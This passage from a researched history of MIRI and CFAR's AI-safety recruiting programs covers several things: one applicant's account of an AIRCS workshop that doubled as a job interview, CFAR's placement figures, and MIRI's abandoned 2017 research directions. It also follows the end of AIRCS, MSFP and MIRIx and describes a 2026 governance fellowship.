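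Milchior said he would have liked to know about that guess beforehand. He had thought MIRI might want developers who would learn the subject after they arrived. That was a reasonable reading, since the recruitment drive required no background in machine learning or research.

### A class and a job interview at once

Milchior complained mainly that the workshop combined teaching, frank personal conversation and a job assessment. In the circles, as he understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who might decide whether to hire him. CFAR's instructors asked participants to practise their techniques on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a salary, and the instructor helping him with it might also have a say in whether he got one. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop, which he saw as part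 of a job interview, while he was still waiting for the result.

The arrangement also affected what Milchior was willing to say in class. In a talk on when advanced AI might arrive, Shlegeris compared the computing done by all the brains on Earth with the computing power of modern machines. As Milchior remembered it, the comparison suggested that a supercomputer could already simulate a human brain and that future ones could simulate the whole evolution of life. Shlegeris then asked what was wrong with the argument. Milchior answered that the simulation would need an environment as well as brains. His deeper objection was that fast hardware isn't enough, because somebody has to know how to write the program. The talk reminded him of students who asked him why their program had failed when they had given him no reason to expect it to work. He kept this objection to himself, partly because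 it was hard to put into words and partly because he thought it probably wouldn't help him get the job.

During a trip to the beach, Milchior told Shlegeris how awkward he found the position. Shlegeris saw the problem but had no solution. Milchior suggested warning candidates in advance, then said that already having MIRI's answer would solve everything, and quickly added that he wasn't asking for it. He later admitted this was dishonest. He was nearly sure MIRI would reject him and would have found the workshop easier if he had known, but he feared asking would lower his chances.

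One MIRI staff member had told Milchior to treat the event as a place to meet people rather than as an interview. That advice was hard to defend after Shlegeris confirmed in his reply that the workshop had determined whether MIRI would make an offer at that point. Shlegeris considered this reasonable, but agreed that it was awkward for people to attend an event with those who were considering hiring them. He said he tried to be as open as he could with candidates, and thought he did warn them about this. Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten the warning.

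Shlegeris rejected Milchior's description of circling as an exercise in being as honest as possible, though he was sorry it had come across that way. Milchior also thought Salamon had given the group a "rule" against explaining AI risk to anyone who had not asked about it, which both Shlegeris and Salamon disputed. Salamon said she usually followed this practice herself, with exceptions, and described it when people asked her for advice, but that neither she nor AIRCS required it of anyone. She pointed out that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI. She also thanked Milchior for describing what had distressed him, and said the staff kept making small adjustments to the format but progress was slow.

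Milchior's memory was imperfect. He reported that one speaker, who had tried to simulate the nervous system of a tiny worm, was now glad that nobody had succeeded. The speaker replied that he had never held that view and wished more neuroscientists were working on the problem. Milchior was alarmed at how much he had misheard in four days. But his complaint about the interview doesn't depend on exact quotations, and Shlegeris conceded its main facts. MIRI could have removed much of the difficulty by excusing job candidates from circling, or by promising that nothing they said there would count in the hiring decision. But it would then have lost some of the close acquaintance with candidates that made the workshops useful for choosing staff.

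Other participants may have minded less. MIRI reported in 2018 that people were "really enjoying" the workshops, though it quoted none of them. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer from a self-driving car company, attended one and then joined MIRI's research staff. Someone familiar with similar gatherings told Milchior that most people enjoyed them very much and managed to ignore the effect on their job prospects, but called the problem widespread and did not know what to do about it. Milchior was glad he had gone. He liked the conversations, which were often more technical than the classes, and thought the staff took good care of people who might find the subject frightening.

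### Explaining a job that MIRI couldn't describe

After all the classes, Milchior still didn't know what anyone could concretely do about alignment, or why the staff thought the risk was so high. When he asked several of them about the risk, one said that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current systems from human-level AI, and another pointed to the speed of progress. Milchior also heard that if AI research stalled, scientists would reach human-level AI by simulating a brain. He doubted that companies or universities would pay for the slow fundamental research he thought this needed. That last conversation took place just after the class on double crux, and he came away with something like a double crux: he was much more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research.

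He never found out why MIRI wanted developers. By the end he felt it would be in bad taste to remind people that he had come about a job, so he didn't ask. MIRI might not have given him a full answer anyway. In November 2018 Soares had announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Shlegeris, who spent the other half of his time on this research, warned people that he couldn't answer many questions about it.

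MIRI feared that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. This doesn't make the calculation faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed rooms, where they knew nobody would pass their ideas on.

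Soares listed recruitment first among the policy's drawbacks. Outsiders would see less of MIRI's research, and MIRI would have fewer chances to try working with them and notice who was good. He promised to work hard to make up for this and recommended AIRCS as a way to get to know MIRI. A few days in a shared house could show engineers what the staff were like and how they argued, but much less about what MIRI was asking them to move to Berkeley to build.

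Edward Kmett was well known among Haskell programmers for maintaining a large share of the language's libraries and popularising "lenses", which let a programmer change one part of a complicated data structure. MIRI hired him in 2018, and he split his time between recruiting and his own project, a language for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI did not count this project among the 2017 research directions. Kmett explained that some of what he wanted to do needed too much outside feedback to be done in private, though he helped with the private projects when they involved something close to what he knew.

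Kmett had been to about eight to ten AIRCS workshops by the time he replied to Milchior's review. He went partly to learn how to talk about AI safety. Functional programmers knew his name, and he didn't want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI because he was unprepared. The workshops let him improve his arguments and test which ones persuaded the hardcore computer scientists and mathematicians he usually talked to. At Milchior's workshop, the two talked at length about Haskell and the theory of programming languages, which Milchior found extremely interesting and quite unrelated to AI. Kmett also enjoyed the conversation, because he needed an expert on logic and automata at the time. Milchior would have loved to work with him, but Kmett already had an assistant.

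## Judging the results, and why the programs ended

Weinstein-Raun and Milchior both attended AIRCS workshops. Weinstein-Raun then joined MIRI, which turned Milchior down. In December 2019, after nearly two years of workshops, CFAR (2019) published figures on what had happened to participants as a whole.

By then 12 of them had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research. MIRI had hired six AIRCS participants, and others had accepted positions at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research organisation Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. Three of the 12 had since left, two from internships and one from a full-time job.

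CFAR thought AIRCS had played "a non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. Its progress report didn't define "non-trivial", but CFAR promised to explain the estimates in a separate document of impact data. The phrase could cover both a programmer who had never thought about alignment before the workshop and someone who was already planning to apply to MIRI and found the introduction useful, so the nine shouldn't all be counted as researchers the field would otherwise have lost.

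### Four or five in every hundred

The 16 workshops in 2018 and 2019 had about 15 to 20 people each, which makes 240 to 320 places in total. The 12 outcomes amount to roughly 4 or 5 per 100 places, and the nine in which CFAR saw a causal role amount to 3 or 4.

These rates are per workshop place, and many people came more than once. If the average participant attended two workshops, there were only 120 to 160 participants, and 7.5% to 10% of them went into safety research. The count was also early, since somebody who attended in autumn 2019 had had at most a few months to change jobs. CFAR said its earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show their effects.

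The figures are also less impressive because Shlegeris had already selected for people MIRI might hire, some of whom would presumably have joined MIRI or a similar organisation anyway. The best way to estimate how many was to follow similar people who applied but couldn't attend, but CFAR did not report such a comparison. It acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without the workshops, and it hoped to hire someone to help collect and analyse more data.

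CFAR also counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop of some sort, and CFAR thought workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15 (23%). The gap between the two percentages is a good reason not to treat attendance as evidence of influence, since people already working on alignment had plenty of reasons to attend. The figures also cover more than AIRCS, and because CFAR counted only people who had ended up in the field, they don't measure how many others attended and returned to their old jobs.

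CFAR guessed that about half its total impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about risks to humanity's survival, technical education at AIRCS and MSFP, and useful friendships. It conceded that the evidence for these was harder for outsiders to check.

The work was hard on the staff, who spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR, five said burnout was a substantial reason. When one reader suggested adding operations staff, a former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in 2018 replied that a shortage of them had little to do with the burnout.

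The financial cost is harder to work out. Open Philanthropy (2019), a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a two-year grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI. The planned activities included the summer program and the computer scientist workshops, but the grant was for general support and also covered research and internships, so it can't be used to calculate the cost per recruit.

AIRCS seems to have achieved MIRI's immediate purpose. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff toward its two-year target of around ten, including one person on a six-month trial, and that a ninth was due to start in February 2020. It said that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. Since MIRI hired six AIRCS participants, the workshops probably supplied most of the new researchers.

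The value of hiring them depended on the value of MIRI's research. CFAR said that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought MIRI's research had little value should think less of CFAR's impact too. Outsiders could hardly judge the research, because MIRI kept most of it private. One independent reviewer, who compared AI safety charities for donors at the end of 2019, thought workshops like AIRCS were a very valuable way into the field for technically talented people, though he had no first-hand experience of them. He was less comfortable with the secrecy, because it could mean either that MIRI had results too dangerous to publish or that it had none worth publishing.

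### The end of AIRCS

In December 2019 MIRI was planning more workshops and expected to add around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Soares admitted that progress on the 2017 research directions had been slower than he expected. He was still hopeful, because each week he felt a little less confused than the week before. The researchers would sometimes notice, for instance, that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He predicted results he would find more exciting "before too long".

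The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020. In March, MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas because of the pandemic. CFAR, which mainly ran residential workshops lasting several days, took a sabbatical and considered holding them online.

That December, MIRI (2020) announced that the 2017 research directions had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there, partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. He did not know whether they had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind the work was wrong.

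Some staff on these projects left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the projects or explored new ones. MIRI had searched hard for programmers who fitted an unusual research program, and that close fit became a disadvantage when the program ended.

The pandemic may have helped bring the research to this point. Many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside, and found that they ran more decisive experiments and changed course faster. MIRI described the move away from its 2017 research directions as the biggest of these changes.

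In October 2021 Salamon gave the clearest account of why the AIRCS workshops had not resumed once people had vaccines. She said MIRI had paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent them researchers because it was hiring for particular research programs, which it had since discontinued. This was a bigger reason than COVID. She was still interested in running similar workshops if other groups would help with the costs or the teaching. In 2023 MIRI was not actively planning more AIRCS workshops but left open the possibility of holding some later.

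### An applicant left waiting

MIRI's change of direction also affected people who were partway through applying. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, the programmer Viktoriya describes applying for a software engineering job on 26 February 2020. She was living in Russia and wanted to leave, partly because she believed her taxes were paying for its wars. She took the Triplebyte quiz on 2 March. A week later, Triplebyte congratulated her on doing particularly well, and Shlegeris rejected her application the same day.

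His letter listed tasks she could do to get back into the process, each of which looked like about a week's work. She chose to do one instead of applying to other American companies before the annual deadline for work visas. Shlegeris said he would get back to her, but the deadline passed without a reply. Two months later he wrote that COVID had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it restarted. She posted about her situation on Less Wrong the next year, and he gave her general career advice, but MIRI never contacted her about the job. She found work in Germany, won a US green card in the visa lottery and joined SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

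Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and used the pandemic as an excuse. The dates don't really support this, since only two months earlier MIRI had been asking donors to pay for more engineers and planning more workshops to find them. More likely, the pandemic did interrupt hiring, and the job no longer existed by the time hiring might have restarted. Even so, MIRI should not have left her to guess, and she pointed out that it had hired at least three other people in the meantime.

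A former MIRI employee replied that the organisation had software for tracking applicants but, as far as he knew, nobody checked whether people were getting answers. Applicants who didn't fit a standard response, or whom staff weren't sure how to judge, often waited a long time or never heard back. He thought Shlegeris had been better at this than he was.

### MSFP and MIRIx end quietly

At the end of 2019 MIRI was considering a shorter Summer Fellows Program for 2020, but it apparently never held one. In July 2025 the application page was still CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, with dates of 9 to 24 August.

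The pandemic would have been reason enough to cancel a residential program in the summer of 2020, but it doesn't explain the years after, and MIRI gave no public explanation. In its later strategy update, MIRI said that in 2021 and 2022 it had kept its agent foundations team the same size and hadn't tried to expand it. A summer program for mathematicians was less useful when MIRI wasn't looking for more of them.

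MIRIx lasted longest, at least nominally. The former employee who replied to Viktoriya had also handled changes to the MIRIx page, and said the page looked the same as when he left. He doubted, for example, that Tom Everitt was still running events in Canberra, since Everitt had moved to Britain. In 2024 MIRI discontinued the program, thanking its organisers and participants but giving no reason.

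By then MIRI had changed its strategy. It later told its supporters that it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and had turned to policy and communications in 2023. It had concluded that alignment research was going much too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments needed to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had first considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group under MIRI's financial sponsorship.

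MIRI did not connect these decisions with the closing of MIRIx. But the decisions removed much of the original reason for MIRIx, since a mathematician could no longer go from a local group to a job on MIRI's agent foundations team.

Some organisers had already built careers in the field. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was the contact for the Oxford group. Vanessa Kosoy, another listed contact, was a MIRI research associate. In 2020 MIRI described her work with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism as some of its most interesting public research. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities under consideration. As with Demski, though, people already heavily involved in the subject were the obvious choice to run a local group, so their later work is weak evidence that MIRIx made them researchers.

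### Had CFAR become a recruiting agency?

In October 2021 a commenter on Less Wrong estimated that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but no longer was. The reply puzzled another reader, because people elsewhere in the discussion had called the two organisations completely different.

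Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, tried to clarify this. He said that between 2015 and 2018 CFAR spent most of its effort on other things, although it ran MSFP and looked for promising people at its ordinary workshops. Some of CFAR's staff started AIRCS in 2018 as a more or less independent project, occasionally using CFAR's logistical support. CFAR gradually put more into it, until AIRCS was one of the two or three most important things it did. In the two years before the discussion, CFAR had done so little work with the public that Sabien didn't think anyone could say whether CFAR was still a route into MIRI.

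The two accounts are consistent, and CFAR's own figures roughly match them. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019, a little below the commenter's 60%. The reader who had been confused accepted the explanation but still thought it was misleading, though probably unintentionally, to answer a complaint about recruiting by saying that the recruiting had recently stopped. That seems fair, given that the pandemic had also stopped nearly everything else CFAR did. CFAR had itself admitted in 2019 that even people who dealt with it extensively often misunderstood its goals, mostly because it had explained itself badly.

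### What the organisers thought later

CFAR resumed its workshops in the autumn of 2025, after a break of about five years. In the announcement, Salamon wrote that she had had something of an existential crisis in 2020. She had come to think that some ways of getting large numbers of people to see a situation the same way were predictably useless, and that her work at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had relied on them too much. If she was right, her recruiting had encouraged the uniform thinking that MIRI's field guide warned against.

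Sabien commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending the new workshops. He said that some CFAR staff had pursued their own agendas, often without telling participants, and had put the participants' interests second or lower. He estimated that this wasn't a problem for at least 95% of participants. He declined to go into detail, and another commenter objected that nobody could answer a charge without knowing what it was. Salamon denied that the charge described her own conduct. She said that when she had wanted to recruit someone for AI safety and this affected how she dealt with them, she had generally told them.

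A former member of the AIRCS staff agreed with her, but remembered a tension much like the one Milchior had complained of. This person said that circling took up about a quarter of the program, and that it could feel callous to spend several days in deeply personal conversation with someone, then decide fairly quickly in a staff meeting that they weren't good enough. The staff discussed this at the time and, in the former staff member's view, handled it well overall. By the same account, most participants had a good experience, and those who didn't mainly thought the workshop was a waste of time.

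The same person recalled that the website had stated very clearly that AIRCS was for recruiting. The version MIRI left online instead describes the goal as providing a place for discussion and introducing some thinking tools. An earlier version may have been clearer about recruiting, and MIRI was open about it with donors.

CFAR still had little systematic evidence about its effects. In late 2025, Salamon asked readers of *What's going on at CFAR?* whether CFAR had helped or harmed them. Shlegeris, who had led much of the recruiting for AIRCS, later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an independent alignment organisation, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often sent it researchers and engineers who didn't fit MIRI's own "far more unusual and constrained" needs.

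### A fellowship for a different kind of researcher

MIRI's most recent program for finding staff focused on AI governance rather than Haskell or logical uncertainty. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications to an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team, which studies how governments could limit or halt the development of advanced AI. Suggested projects included working out which signals from a monitored computer chip would reveal that someone was secretly using it to train an AI system, and analysing the US president's legal powers to stop AI development.

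Fellows would work 40 hours a week for $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in total. They would spend the first week in Berkeley choosing or designing a project, then seven weeks carrying it out, usually from home, with guidance from the team. As with AIRCS, one of the main goals was to find full-time employees. But MIRI would judge candidates on two months of paid work, which is close to the trials Shlegeris had come to prefer. Candidates also wouldn't have to discuss their feelings in front of a possible employer. The announcement stated that MIRI couldn't sponsor visas, so applicants in Viktoriya's position knew this in advance.

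The fellowship ran in the summer of 2026. Afterwards MIRI published the reading lists and research advice it had prepared for the fellows as a guide, partly because it did not plan to run another fellowship in the near future. It had found that promising people in the field had usually spent significant time learning about it before joining a fellowship or internship. The guide is meant to fill a newcomer's first couple of dozen hours after an introductory course. Seven years earlier, MIRI's researchers had told its local groups not to put off research until they had done the reading.
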